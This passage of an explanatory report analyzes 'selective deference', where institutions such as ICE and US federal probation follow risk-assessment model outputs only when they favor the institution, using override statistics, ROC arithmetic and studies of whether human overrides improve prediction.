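# Selective Deference: Accepting AI Outputs Only When They Favor the Institution

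## What is selective deference?

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers decide whether to detain or release noncitizens, with advice on each case from a risk-assessment program. Hausman (2025) found in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* that before June 2017, officers rejected well over half of the program's recommendations to release but almost none of its recommendations to detain.

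Selective deference means following a model's outputs when they favor the institution using it and discarding them otherwise. A model here is any statistical or machine-learning system, from a short points scale to a neural network, that turns recorded facts about a case into a prediction or recommendation. An output favors the institution when it supports an outcome that saves the institution money, work or blame, or that serves its declared policy. For ICE, that outcome was detention, which the agency chose to use more in 2017. For a bank that screens payments for money laundering, it is often clearing a payment, because every alert takes an investigator's time.

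In this report, a flag is an output that recommends adverse action, such as detaining a person, investigating an account, or removing a post. A clear is an output that recommends no adverse action. ICE officers followed flags and discarded clears, while a bank with too few investigators has reason to follow clears and discard flags.

Institutions that use models for serious decisions usually have a person make the final decision. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, note that many people regard this person as a critical check on the model's biases. But an official who overrides the model only when it clears someone can correct only the cases it missed, which doesn't help people it flagged by mistake.

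### Scores, thresholds and errors

Most of these models produce a score, such as a 65% probability that a defendant will reoffend. To turn the score into advice, someone has to choose the threshold above which the model flags a case. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in court, treats this choice as a value judgment rather than an empirical question. A lower threshold flags more of the people who would reoffend, but also more of those who would not.

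Take 100 cases, of which 40 warrant action and 60 do not, and suppose that the model sorts them like this:

| | Warrants action | Does not warrant action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags | 32 | 18 | 50 |
| Model clears | 8 | 42 | 50 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The true positive rate is the share of cases warranting action in which the institution acts. The false positive rate is the share of cases not warranting action in which it acts anyway. If staff follow every output, the true positive rate is 32 out of 40, or 80%, and the false positive rate is 18 out of 60, or 30%. The 8 cases in the lower left cell are misses, or false negatives. Accuracy (74 correct outputs out of 100) is a poor substitute for the two rates. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that where fewer than 5% of arrestees reoffend, a model that never predicted reoffending would be right more than 95% of the time.

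Lowering the threshold raises both rates. The ROC curve (short for "receiver operating characteristic") plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under it, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen case warranting action scores higher than a randomly chosen case that does not, so it measures how well the model ranks cases regardless of the threshold. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 is perfect ranking. One systematic review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite found AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73 for six instruments that American courts use before trial. Tools with AUCs in this range wrongly flag many cases and miss many others, so an office that never finds a mistaken flag may not be checking for them.

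Calibration is a separate property that measures how closely a model's stated probabilities match the actual ones. Among people given a 10% chance of reoffending by a well-calibrated model, about 10% reoffend. A model can rank people well by risk and still be poorly calibrated. For example, halving every score of a calibrated model would leave its ROC curve unchanged but make nearly every stated probability wrong. Few validation studies of criminal risk tools report calibration.

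### Overrides and their direction

An override is a human decision that departs from the model's recommendation. Since the model can flag or clear and the human can follow or override, there are four combinations. The table below shows them for two imaginary offices, A and B, that each receive the 100 outputs above.

| | Human follows | Human departs |
|---|---|---|
| Model flags (50 cases) | Adverse action. A: 45, B: 50 | No action. A: 5, B: 0 |
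| Model clears (50 cases) | No action. A: 45, B: 40 | Adverse action. A: 5, B: 10 |

Office A overrides 10% of flags and 10% of clears, so it acts against 50 people, the same number the model flagged. Office B overrides 20% of clears and no flags, so it acts against 60. Both offices would report an override rate of 10%.

The single figure conceals the difference because it is an average of two rates, one for flags and one for clears, weighted by how common each output is:

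overall rate = (share of flags × override rate for flags) + (share of clears × override rate for clears)

The rarer an output is, the less rejecting it affects the overall override rate. If a model flags 10 cases in 100, and staff reject every flag but accept all the other outputs, the override rate is only 10%.

US federal probation officers, for example, score people under supervision with the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, a 15-item instrument with four risk levels, and may then assign a different level. Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten studied 58,524 assessments from 2012 and 2013 in *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision*. Officers had overridden the instrument's rating in 9.4% of them. They overrode 12.5% of low-risk ratings (about 2,550 people) but only 0.2% of high-risk ratings (fewer than ten people). Officers can only raise the lowest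 level and only lower the highest, so honest disagreement in both directions could produce some of this difference. Still, the overrides doubled the share of people at the highest level, from 5.7% to 11.4%.

The overall override rate can also fall while the asymmetry grows. According to Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention*, a 2015 government review found an override rate of nearly 22% for the immigration tool in its first year and 7.6% after changes to the algorithm in 2014. In *The Human Factor*, Koulish and Calvo (2019) compared officers' recorded dissents by risk rating under a 2012 version of the tool and a 2016 version. Dissent fell overall, but much further for high-risk ratings than for low-risk ones, which widened the gap between them. Koulish and Calvo call the greater readiness to dissent from low-risk ratings "punitive bias".

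Judges can override algorithmic recommendations in favor of either detention or release, so the direction has to be measured rather than assumed from the type of institution. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) collects evidence from several American jurisdictions in which judges often overrode release recommendations to detain defendants. But Hausman cites a criminal bail setting in which judges overrode 12% of release recommendations and more than half of detention recommendations.

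### Three routes to the same result

Selective deference is most visible in individual decisions, when staff may depart from the model in either direction but almost always depart in the same one. Federal probation policy permits officers to move a person's risk level up or down. In *Risk Assessment Overrides*, a study of 259,571 people, Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020) found that nearly all overrides raised the risk level. Discretion does not have to produce that pattern. The same article describes a Canadian sample of 3,646 people, on probation or released from custody, in which staff lowered the risk level 144 times and raised it 93 times.

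Selective deference can also result from a rule that allows departures from the score in only one direction. In California child welfare, a caseworker making the initial risk assessment of a family may raise the scored risk level but may not lower it. At the later reassessment, the worker may move it one step either way. The reasoning is that the worker knows the family after six months or more. Certain serious conditions also put a family in the highest category regardless of its score. The asymmetry in the initial assessment doesn't depend on the worker's inclinations, because the form has no option to lower the risk level.

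In practice, these two routes combine. About two-thirds of the federal overrides in 2012 and 2013 rested on policy categories, and most of those concerned people classed as sex offenders. Policy recommends placing them at the highest level while an officer reviews the case. An officer signed each override, but written guidance did much to determine its direction. The term "one-way override policy" therefore covers both a rule and a settled practice that produces overrides almost entirely in one direction.

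In the third route, the institution changes what the human sees and leaves the human decision alone. It can move the threshold, limit the number of alerts, or remove an option from the list of outputs the model may recommend. Suppose office C lowers its threshold until the model flags 60 of the 100 cases, then follows every output. It acts against as many people as office B does, though not necessarily the same people, and reports an override rate of zero.

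U.S. Bank did something similar in the opposite direction. FinCEN (2018), the US Treasury bureau that enforces the money-laundering laws, found that the bank had capped the number of alerts its monitoring software would generate for investigation. It also found that the bank had set the cap without accounting for the legitimate alerts that would be lost, and that the bank's own anti-money-laundering staff had warned against it. Those alerts never reached an investigator, so no one had to dismiss them. ICE used the remaining variant in June 2017, when it removed release from the recommendations its tool could make.

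Each route to selective deference leaves evidence in a different place. Case-by-case overrides appear in decision logs, and one-way rules appear in manuals and forms. A changed threshold or a cap on alerts may appear only in the software's configuration, where a review of the decision logs alone would miss it.

### Automation bias, distrust and selective adherence

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice too readily, whatever that advice is. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes an early flight-simulator experiment in which an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three-quarters of the pilots did so, compared with a quarter of those using a traditional checklist. Acting on a bad cue in this way is an error of commission. People make errors of omission when they trust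 the absence of a warning, as when a pilot on autopilot fails to correct a drift in altitude because no alarm has sounded. The bias therefore applies both when a system flags something and when it doesn't, so an ICE officer with automation bias would have followed advice to release people as readily as advice to detain them.

The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is a general reluctance to use a model's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, treat the two as opposite forms of miscalibrated trust, and *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes them as over-compliance and under-compliance. Both tendencies concern how much people defer. In the override table, automation bias would produce few departures in either row, and aversion would produce many in both. Selective deference produces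 many in one row and few in the other, which no single level of trust in the model can explain.

Selective deference may involve no trust in the model at all. An officer who had decided to detain everyone would agree with every flag and override every clear result without reading the screen. Decision logs record agreement, but agreement with a flag is weak evidence that the flag changed the decision. To find out whether the model has any influence, a researcher needs to know what the same staff would have decided without it, or to observe what they do when its advice changes.

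Selective adherence is more similar to selective deference. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, who tested it in survey experiments in the Netherlands, define it as adopting algorithmic advice when it matches stereotypes about the person concerned. It is a tendency of individuals and depends on who the case is about, so the same official might accept a high score for a member of one group and reject it for a member of another. Selective deference depends instead on what the output would mean for the institution, and it can persist when staff hold no stereotypes or have all been replaced since the rule was written. The two can occur together, as when an agency that favors detention employs officers who override outputs that clear someone more often for some nationalities than for others.

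### What an asymmetry leaves open

A lopsided override table is a reason to investigate, but it does not show that anyone acted in bad faith, or even that the overrides were mistaken.

Overrides can all go in one direction even when staff take every score at face value, because one kind of error may do more harm than the other. Suppose a calibrated model flags every case above 50%, while the staff believe, with good reason, that missing a case does twice as much harm as acting wrongly. For them, action is worthwhile above a probability of one third, where the expected harm of the two errors is equal. They will therefore override the model whenever it clears a case scoring between 33% and 50%, but they will never override a flag. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a similar difference among judges: strict judges accept more needless detentions to avoid releasing someone who will offend, while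 lenient judges make the opposite trade-off, and neither preference is necessarily irrational. In such a case the disagreement is about where the threshold belongs, and the institution could settle it openly by moving the threshold.

Staff may also have information that the tool lacks. A judge may see remorse or a gang tattoo that is missing from the tool's inputs, and if the missing facts are mostly aggravating, well-informed overrides will mostly be upward. The tool may also be biased in one direction. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report a study of pretrial decisions in which a widely used risk tool had a higher false positive rate than judges deciding without it, which suggests that its advice on cash bail was needlessly harsh. Judges who mainly overrode that tool's flags could well have been correcting its errors.

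Fear of blame can have the same effect on a conscientious person. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) models a decision-maker for whom a recommendation both conveys information and sets the reference point against which he measures the outcome. Losses relative to that point weigh more than equal gains. If software advises a doctor to order a test, she may order it even if she would otherwise have judged it unnecessary, because she fears missing a diagnosis after ignoring the advice. If the software advises against the test, she may feel more justified in skipping it, but ordering it anyway exposes her to much less blame than skipping a recommended test would. She therefore has more reason to follow one recommendation than the other, although no employer has told her which to favor. Under certain regularity assumptions, the model implies that if departing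 from one recommendation becomes worse for the user, designers should make the tool give that recommendation less often.

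## How do one-way overrides change the error rates?

In the earlier example, Office B overrode 10 of the model's 50 clears and none of its flags. The effect on its error rates depends on which ten cases the staff picked. Eight of the 50 clears were misses. If the staff found all eight, they raised the true positive rate from 80% to 100% and the false positive rate from 30% to only 33%. If they found none, the true positive rate stayed at 80% and the false positive rate rose to 47%. Describing overrides therefore requires two rates, one for cases that warrant action and one for cases that do not.

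### The formulas

Let TPR and FPR be the model's true and false positive rates when staff follow every output. Suppose that staff accept every flag but turn some clears into action. Call q1 the share of wrongly cleared cases they act on, and q0 the share of rightly cleared cases they act on. The model clears a fraction 1 − TPR of the cases that warrant action, and staff recover a fraction q1 of those. The same reasoning applies to the cases that do not warrant action, so the new rates are:

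TPR′ = TPR + q1(1 − TPR)

FPR′ = FPR + q0(1 − FPR)

In the mirror case, staff accept every clear but discard some flags, as an overloaded bank might. If they discard a share r1 of the correct flags and r0 of the mistaken ones, the rates become:

TPR′ = TPR(1 − r1)

FPR′ = FPR(1 − r0)

These formulas imply that one-way overrides limit even staff who make no mistakes. Staff who only override clears leave every mistaken flag in place, so the false positive rate cannot fall below the model's own. If they only discard flags, the model's misses remain, and the true positive rate cannot rise above the model's own.

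### Overrides made at random

Suppose a model reviews 10,000 cases, of which 2,000 warrant action, with a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 15%. It flags 1,400 cases correctly and 1,200 by mistake. If the institution acts on every flag, precision, the share of actions that are warranted, is 1,400 out of 2,600, or 54%. The model clears the other 7,400 cases, 600 of them by mistake.

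Now suppose staff act on half of the clears, picked without regard to whether the case warrants action, so that q1 and q0 are both 50%. They catch 300 of the 600 misses and act wrongly in 3,400 of the other 6,800 cases. The true positive rate rises to 85% and the false positive rate to 57.5%, while precision falls to 27%.

A manager who looked only at the true positive rate would see an improvement, but tossing a coin over each clear would have produced the same one. When q1 and q0 both equal q, subtracting one formula from the other gives:

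TPR′ − FPR′ = (1 − q)(TPR − FPR)

The gap between the two rates measures how much more often the office acts when action is warranted than when it is not. Here the overrides shrink it from 55 percentage points to 27.5. Extra layers of review shrink it further. If three reviewers in turn each override a random 20% of the clears that reach them, the gap falls to 0.8 cubed, or about half, of its original size. The remaining clears are also no safer, since 8% of them are misses (300 of 3,700), the same share as before the overrides (600 of 7,400).

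On an ROC plot, the upper right corner stands for always acting and the lower left for never acting, as Provost and Fawcett explain in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*. Scott, Niranjan and Prager proved in *Realisable Classifiers* that choosing at random between two classifiers' outputs gives a result on the straight line between their two points. An office that overrides clears at random is in effect choosing between the model and a rule of always acting, so its result moves in a straight line from the model's point towards the upper right corner, and is halfway there when q is 50%.

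Discarding flags at random moves the result towards the lower left corner instead. If staff throw away half the flags in the example, the true positive rate falls to 35% and the false positive rate to 7.5%. Precision stays at 54%, because they discard correct and mistaken flags in equal proportion. An office that checked only what share of the cases it pursued were correct would not notice that it was catching half as many.

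Random overriding is a simplification, but some real decisions come close to it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied American bail decisions in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* and found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. For most of the judges, these overrides were no better than random.

### Comparison with moving the threshold

An office that wants to act more often could simply lower the model's threshold. Comparing the two policies requires the whole ROC curve, and so an assumption about how scores are distributed. A common one, which Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues (2026) set out in *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics*, is that scores can be rescaled to follow two normal distributions, with a higher mean for the cases that warrant action. If both distributions also have a variance of 1, the distance d between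 their means fixes the entire curve:

TPR = Φ(d + Φ⁻¹(FPR))

Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. A true positive rate of 70% at a false positive rate of 15% implies that d is about 1.56, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.87.

If the threshold were lowered until the false positive rate reached 57.5%, this model would catch about 96% of the cases that warrant action, compared with 85% for random overrides at the same rate. The model could catch 85% with a false positive rate of only 30%, which means 2,400 unwarranted actions instead of 4,600. Lowering the threshold works better because it adds the cases just below it, where misses are most common, while random overrides are just as likely to add the lowest-scoring cases, where misses are few.

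The table compares each policy with a threshold that gives the same false positive rate. It includes a set of informed overrides, with q1 at 60% and q0 at 20%.

| Policy | TPR | FPR | Cases acted on | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow every output | 70% | 15% | 2,600 | 54% |
| Override half of clears at random | 85% | 57.5% | 6,300 | 27% |
| Lower threshold, same FPR | 96% | 57.5% | about 6,500 | 29% |
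| Informed overrides of clears | 88% | 32% | 4,320 | 41% |
| Lower threshold, same FPR | 86% | 32% | about 4,300 | 40% |
| Discard half of flags at random | 35% | 7.5% | 1,300 | 54% |
| Higher threshold, same FPR | 55% | 7.5% | about 1,700 | 65% |

### When overrides add information

The informed staff in the table catch 360 of the 600 misses but act wrongly in 1,360 other cases, so almost four in five of their overrides are mistakes. Even so, they catch about 35 more cases than the model could with its threshold set to give the same false positive rate. The share of overrides that are wrong is therefore a poor measure of whether staff are helping.

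A better test is to compare the combined result with the model's own ROC curve. Overrides add information to the decisions only if that result lies above the curve. As long as higher scores mean higher risk, someone who knew only the scores could do no better than to pick a threshold or choose at random between two. A result above anything achievable this way must reflect information missing from the score.

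The comparison should use the curve's convex hull, which bridges any dents with straight lines, because an institution can choose randomly between thresholds. Provost and Fawcett show that a new classifier can be the best choice under some set of costs only if it extends the hull. The adjustment matters most for coarse tools. An instrument with four risk levels has only three thresholds, so its curve is a few points joined by straight lines.

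Staff can beat chance and still fail this test. Staff who act on 20% of the correct clears would catch 20% of the misses by chance, but they need to catch about 54% to match a lower threshold. If they catch 40%, they do twice as well as chance, but the office would still do better to ignore their overrides and lower the threshold. The test also needs a large sample, because the informed staff's advantage is less than two percentage points. If only 200 cases warranted action instead of 2,000, the standard error of the true positive rate alone would be larger than that.

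*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* reports that 10% of judges outperformed the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness when they overrode it. An average over all the judges would hide this group's better performance.

When reviewers give graded judgments instead of a yes or no, researchers can plot an ROC curve for their final judgments and compare the area under it with the area under the AI's curve. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) used this method in lie detection to test whether people's departures from an AI's predictions helped separate deceptive statements from truthful ones. People who reject an accusatory judgment, as the title describes, are discarding a flag.

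Staff may know something useful even when their result falls below the curve. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine et al., 2023) gives an example in which an outcome depends on two facts, X and U, plus noise. The algorithm uses X precisely but has no access to U, while the expert sees both but registers only whether each is positive or negative. The algorithm can be much more accurate, but the expert's prediction still contains information about U that no algorithm trained only on X could supply.

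Alur and colleagues detect such information by testing whether the expert's decision still predicts the outcome once the recorded facts are known. They pair cases with nearly identical records, randomly swap the two expert decisions within each pair, and repeat this many times. If the expert were using only the record, the swapped decisions would fit the outcomes about as well as the real ones. When they applied the test to emergency physicians deciding whether to admit patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding, they found that the physicians were using information missing from a standard risk score, even though the score was arguably more accurate than they were. In a case like this, banning overrides would discard what the physicians know, and leaving overrides as they are would waste much of it.

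### Believing the positive and believing the negative

Medical statisticians worked out the same arithmetic for patients who take two diagnostic tests. Under the "believe the positive" rule, a patient counts as positive if either test is positive. Under "believe the negative", both must be positive. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) also call these the OR and AND rules in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*. If human review is treated as the second test, staff who may override only a model's clears are applying the OR rule, and staff who may discard only its flags are applying the AND rule.

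Thompson (2003), in *Assessing the diagnostic accuracy of a sequence of tests*, gives the formula for sensitivity, the medical name for the true positive rate, when only patients negative on the first test take the second:

combined sensitivity = 1 − P(second test negative | first test negative, disease present) × (1 − sensitivity of first test)

The probability in this formula is 1 − q1, and substituting it gives the expression for TPR′ above. Thompson also notes that believing the positive never lowers sensitivity and never raises specificity (1 minus the false positive rate) relative to either test alone. Believing the negative does the reverse. False positives accumulate when screening is repeated and any positive is believed. In a ten-year study of breast screening that Thompson cites, a third of the women had an abnormal result that needed follow-up although they had no cancer.

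Politser (1982) explored numerically how correlation between tests affects their combined performance. *The Predictive Value of Simple Rules for Combining Two Diagnostic Tests* (Marshall, 1989) analyzed the precision of such rules. Fanshawe and colleagues write that believing the positive usually lowers precision but makes negative results more trustworthy. Random overrides are worse because they lower precision and leave the reliability of negative results unchanged.

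Correlation matters because q1 is the reviewer's true positive rate among only the cases that the model missed, which can differ from the reviewer's rate across all cases. Suppose a reviewer working alone would catch 1,200 of the 2,000 cases that warrant action. Those 1,200 might all be among the 1,400 that the model already flags, which makes q1 zero, or they might include all 600 of the model's misses, which makes q1 100%. The combined true positive rate could therefore be anything from 70% to 100%. If the reviewer and the model made independent errors, it would be 88%, but Fanshawe and colleagues call independence a strong assumption. Staff who read the same file as the model may well miss the same cases.

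Without data on how the two parties' results overlap, only bounds on the combined error rates are available. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* repeats two bounds from a textbook by Pepe. If a positive from either test counts as positive, the combined false positive rate is at most the sum of the two tests' false positive rates. If both tests must be positive, the combined true positive rate is at least the sum of their true positive rates minus one. Mastrianni and colleagues show that when either party can trigger action, the best reviewer finds true cases the model misses but makes the same false alarms, because a shared false alarm counts only once.

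They also tested the rules on mammograms. In one American dataset, the algorithm was weaker than the radiologists, with an AUC of 0.79 against 0.85. The radiologists alone had a true positive rate of 76% and a false positive rate of 23%. When low algorithm scores could cancel a radiologist's positive reading, at the most aggressive of three settings, those rates fell to 62% and 7%. The algorithm had discarded about 72% of the mistaken positives and 18% of the correct ones. At false positive rates this low, the fitted curve for the combination lay above the radiologists' own, so a weaker algorithm can still improve on the radiologists' results. In a Dutch dataset where the algorithm far outperformed the radiologists, combining it with a radiologist improved on the radiologist but never on the algorithm alone.

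A combination can also improve one kind of output while worsening the other. Macaskill, Walter and colleagues (2002), in *Assessing the gain in diagnostic performance when combining two diagnostic tests*, compare tests by likelihood ratios, which measure how far a positive or negative result should shift the odds that a condition is present. The positive ratio is TPR/FPR. Informed overrides in the 10,000-case example reduce it from 4.7 to 2.75, so an action becomes weaker evidence that a case warranted it. The negative ratio, (1 − TPR)/(1 − FPR), falls from 0.35 to 0.18, so a decision to clear a case becomes stronger evidence that it did not warrant action. When neither option is better on both ratios, Macaskill and colleagues count the extra correct and incorrect positives. In this example, the overrides add nearly four unwarranted actions for each additional warranted one. Whether that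 is acceptable depends on how harmful each kind of error is.

### Why advertised accuracy does not describe the system in use

A vendor could truthfully advertise the model in the example as 82% accurate. But only 51% of decisions are correct in the office that overrides half of the clears at random, compared with 81% in the office that discards half of the flags. The second office, however, catches only half as many of the cases that warrant action as it would by following the model.

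The advertised figure describes the model's outputs, but people are affected by the office's decisions, which also depend on q1 and q0, or r1 and r0. Validating the model alone cannot measure these quantities. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study in which judges who received a pretrial risk tool's recommendations followed them 70% of the time. These judges' false positive and false negative rates did not differ significantly from those of judges without the tool. In a laboratory experiment they also cite, people who saw algorithmic advice predicted more accurately than people who did not, but much less accurately than the algorithm. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* draws on several such experiments to argue that people typically misjudge when to depart from the advice.

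An institution cannot assume that its staff's measured override rates will hold under a new model or threshold. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026), people checked matches made by commercial face recognition algorithms. Stricter settings produced fewer false matches, but reviewers became progressively worse at spotting the ones that remained, perhaps because those faces looked more alike. Their detection rate at the strictest threshold was less than half the rate at lower ones. Mastrianni and colleagues expect radiologists to adjust too. Radiologists who know that the algorithm has already removed the most likely negatives may recall a larger share of the patients they see.

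## Do overrides of criminal risk scores improve prediction?

Most of the evidence comes from community supervision, where officers score people on probation or parole and then decide how closely to watch them. The largest study, by Cohen and colleagues, covers 259,571 people whom US federal probation officers first scored with the Post Conviction Risk Assessment between August 2012 and July 2017. Officers overrode the instrument's risk level for 27,480 people (10.6%), and about 99% of these overrides raised the level.

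The ends of the scale account for little of that asymmetry, because more than 98% of overrides were also upward at the two middle levels, where officers can move a person either way. Written policy does not fully explain it either. Policy categories, mainly sex offenses, produced 52% of the overrides. Officers made the other 13,228 at their own discretion, subject to a supervisor's approval, and about 98% of those also raised the level.

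### Accuracy before and after the override

Cohen and colleagues recorded who had a new arrest within two years of the assessment. For the people whose risk levels officers had overridden, they calculated one AUC from the instrument's levels and another from the officers' levels.

| Type of override | People | AUC, instrument's level | AUC, officer's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| All overrides | 27,480 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
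| Sex-offense policy | 12,321 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Other policy | 1,931 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Discretionary | 13,228 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

The sex-offense policy was almost bound to produce an AUC near 0.5 because it put 93% of the people it covered at the highest level, and a scale that gives nearly everyone the same value cannot rank them. Discretionary overrides lowered the AUC less because they mostly moved people up by one level, which kept much of the original order.

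These figures do not show whether the people officers moved up were riskier than their scores implied. Suppose officers correctly identified 100 people with varying scores who were all very likely to reoffend, and moved them all to the top level. The AUC within that group would fall to 0.5, even though the ranking of the whole caseload would improve.

A more direct check is the arrest rate of people at the level where an override put them. Overrides placed 17,001 people at the highest level, raising its share of the caseload from 8.5% to about 15%. Of these people, 16.9% had a new arrest, compared with 18.9% of the whole caseload. Discretionary overrides placed 5,169 people at the second level, nearly all of them moved up from the lowest. Their arrest rate was 7.6%, compared with 20.6% among people with discretionary overrides whom the instrument had originally put at the second level.

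A Canadian study of 388 youths, which Cohen and colleagues summarize, examined sexual reoffending. This may be a better outcome than a new arrest for any crime when judging overrides for people convicted of sex offenses, since officers who err on the side of caution are worried about a rarer and more serious crime. Staff overrode the instrument for 74% of the youths with sexual offenses and 42% of the others, always upward. The adjusted levels predicted sexual, violent and non-violent reoffending less well than the original ones.

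### The matched comparison and the recorded reasons

People with overrides differ from the rest of the federal caseload. For example, they are older on average and more of them are white. Cohen and colleagues therefore matched 92% of them with someone without an override who was similar in age, sex, race, judicial district and scores in the instrument's five domains. At the same supervision level, people with overrides had about 60% lower odds of a new arrest.

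The regression holds the final supervision level constant, so it compares people whom officers moved from the lowest level to the highest with people whose own scores put them at the highest. The odds in the regression imply an arrest rate of about 39% for the second group. Even if overrides contained no information about risk, people moved up would have fewer arrests than others at their new level. The comparison therefore suggests that the overrides were uninformative, but it doesn't show that these people were safer than their original scores implied. An earlier study of the same system found that people moved up reoffended at about the same rate as others at their original level.

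The reasons officers recorded for discretionary overrides help explain why the overrides added so little. Over half concerned things the instrument already measures, such as substance abuse, criminal history, noncompliance, employment and friends. Cohen and colleagues call this double-counting. Substance abuse was the most common reason, cited in 25% of the overrides. Counting a drug problem a second time improves prediction only if the instrument gives it too little weight, as an officer might reasonably believe, but the arrest rates show no sign that it did.

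Some of the reasons officers gave for overrides were not predictions. In about 9% of discretionary overrides, they cited location monitoring, which adds to an officer's workload whatever the person's risk. Frechette and Lussier (2023), in *Betting Against the Odds*, studied 15,744 adults in Québec and attributed overrides to a perceived gap between predicting risk and managing it. It is unfair to officers to judge a workload decision by its predictive accuracy, but recording that decision as a higher risk level makes the level a worse guide for anyone who later reads it as a prediction.

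### Could stricter supervision explain the low arrest rates?

People at a higher risk level get closer supervision, which may prevent crime, so some overrides that look mistaken in the arrest data could have been successes. Cohen and colleagues reject this explanation because the arrest rate for all overridden people is 15.0% under both the original and the adjusted levels.

That inference is not valid. Both figures count the same arrests among the same 27,480 people, so the total could not change however the researchers sorted the people. Suppose that 1,000 people would have had an arrest rate of 30% under ordinary supervision, and that closer supervision cut it to 15%. The rate is 15% whether the researchers sort them by original or adjusted level. The 30% is not in the data, because nobody observed these people under ordinary supervision.

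*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for bail decisions that sorts defendants by whether they would have a new arrest with and without an intervention. "Safe" people would have no new arrest either way, while "preventable" cases would have one only without the intervention. Others would be arrested either way, or only because of the intervention. Applied to supervision, an upward override prevents an arrest only in a preventable case. But under closer supervision, neither safe nor preventable cases end in an arrest, so researchers cannot tell them apart by their outcomes.

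An experiment could separate the two explanations. A probation office could grant a random half of officers' requests for upward overrides. If people in the refused half were arrested about as often as others at their original risk level, the officers had misjudged the risk. If they were arrested more often than people in the granted half, closer supervision had prevented some arrests. Both could be true. Where an office assigns people to officers at random, researchers could instead compare the entire caseloads of officers who override often and officers who rarely do, provided the officers don't also differ in other ways that affect arrests.

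In *Striking a Balance*, Assamidanov and Powell (2023) studied 8,352 people on parole in Georgia whose scores were close to a cutoff between supervision levels. They describe the assignment of parole officers as random. Officers chose stricter supervision than the algorithm recommended for 1,254 people and more lenient supervision for 941. Stricter overrides were associated with a three-year rearrest rate 5 to 8 percentage points lower, while lenient overrides made no detectable difference.

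But the regression compares people who received overrides with people who did not, rather than one officer's caseload with another's. Randomly assigning officers does not make their choices about whom to override random. Assamidanov and Powell argue that officers chose stricter supervision for people who were more likely to reoffend, so the true benefit is larger than the estimate. Their data suggest that it could also be smaller. The people under stricter overrides had more violent convictions, but they were also older and had fewer drug and property arrests, which could mean a lower chance of being arrested for anything.

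Even taken at face value, the Georgia estimate is too small to explain the low arrest rate among people whom federal officers moved to the highest level. A drop of 8 points from a base of about 62% is a reduction of roughly one-eighth. If the people moved up had really been as risky as others at that level, closer supervision would have had to cut their arrest rate from about 39% to 17%, a reduction of more than half. Many federal overrides raised people by two or three levels, so the effect could have been larger than in Georgia, but supervision probably explains only part of the gap.

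### Other supervision and youth studies

The federal result is fairly typical. *A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use* (2025) covered 21 studies of eight instruments. In the studies that analyzed overridden offenders separately, the pooled AUC was 0.674 before the override (95% confidence interval 0.638 to 0.711) and 0.593 after it (0.540 to 0.646). Like the federal figures, these averages are limited because they measure ranking only within the group that staff chose to override.

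Some Canadian research avoids that limitation by including people without overrides. In a study of more than 26,000 adults that Cohen and colleagues review, including overrides significantly weakened the correlation between risk level and reoffending for both Aboriginal and non-Aboriginal people. *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* (Orton, Hogan and Wormith, 2021) analyzed records on 40,539 people in Ontario. Staff had overridden the instrument in 15.4% of cases, and 94.1% of the overrides raised the risk level. The adjusted levels generally predicted reoffending less well than the unadjusted ones.

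The pattern also appears among young people. *Clinical Overrides With the YLS/CMI* (Parent, Bilodeau and colleagues, 2023) found overrides in 32.5% of cases in a sample of 597 youths from one region of Québec. Almost all were upward (30.3% of cases), and they did not improve prediction. Upward overrides were more common for youths with higher scores for criminal history, friends, personality and attitudes, all of which the instrument had already counted. *Professional Discretion and the Predictive Validity of a Juvenile Risk Assessment Instrument* (McCafferty, 2017) likewise found that original risk levels predicted reoffending better than adjusted ones among youths in Ohio. Cohen and colleagues report that this difference was not statistically significant. It could hardly have been large, since staff had overridden only about 7% of cases.

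The exception is Guay and Parent's study of Canadians on probation or released from custody, in which downward overrides outnumbered upward ones. Staff overrode only 6.5% of cases. The instrument was the Level of Service/Case Management Inventory, which staff elsewhere in Canada had overridden mostly upward, so the tool alone does not determine the direction of overrides. The AUC for people with overrides still fell. Staff who lean toward leniency can also make a score less accurate, and an agency that changed only the direction of its overrides might not improve prediction.

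### Judges depart in both directions

The evidence from courts is more mixed. Angelova and colleagues found that bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city rejected recommendations to detain far more often than recommendations to release. Two randomized trials, one in Dane County, Wisconsin, and one in four Utah counties, tested a different tool, the Public Safety Assessment. Judges saw its recommendations in some cases but not in others. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analyzed the Wisconsin trial in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), and Imai and colleagues analyzed the much larger Utah trial, which had 9,855 cases. The table shows override rates calculated from their counts for the cases in which judges saw the recommendation.

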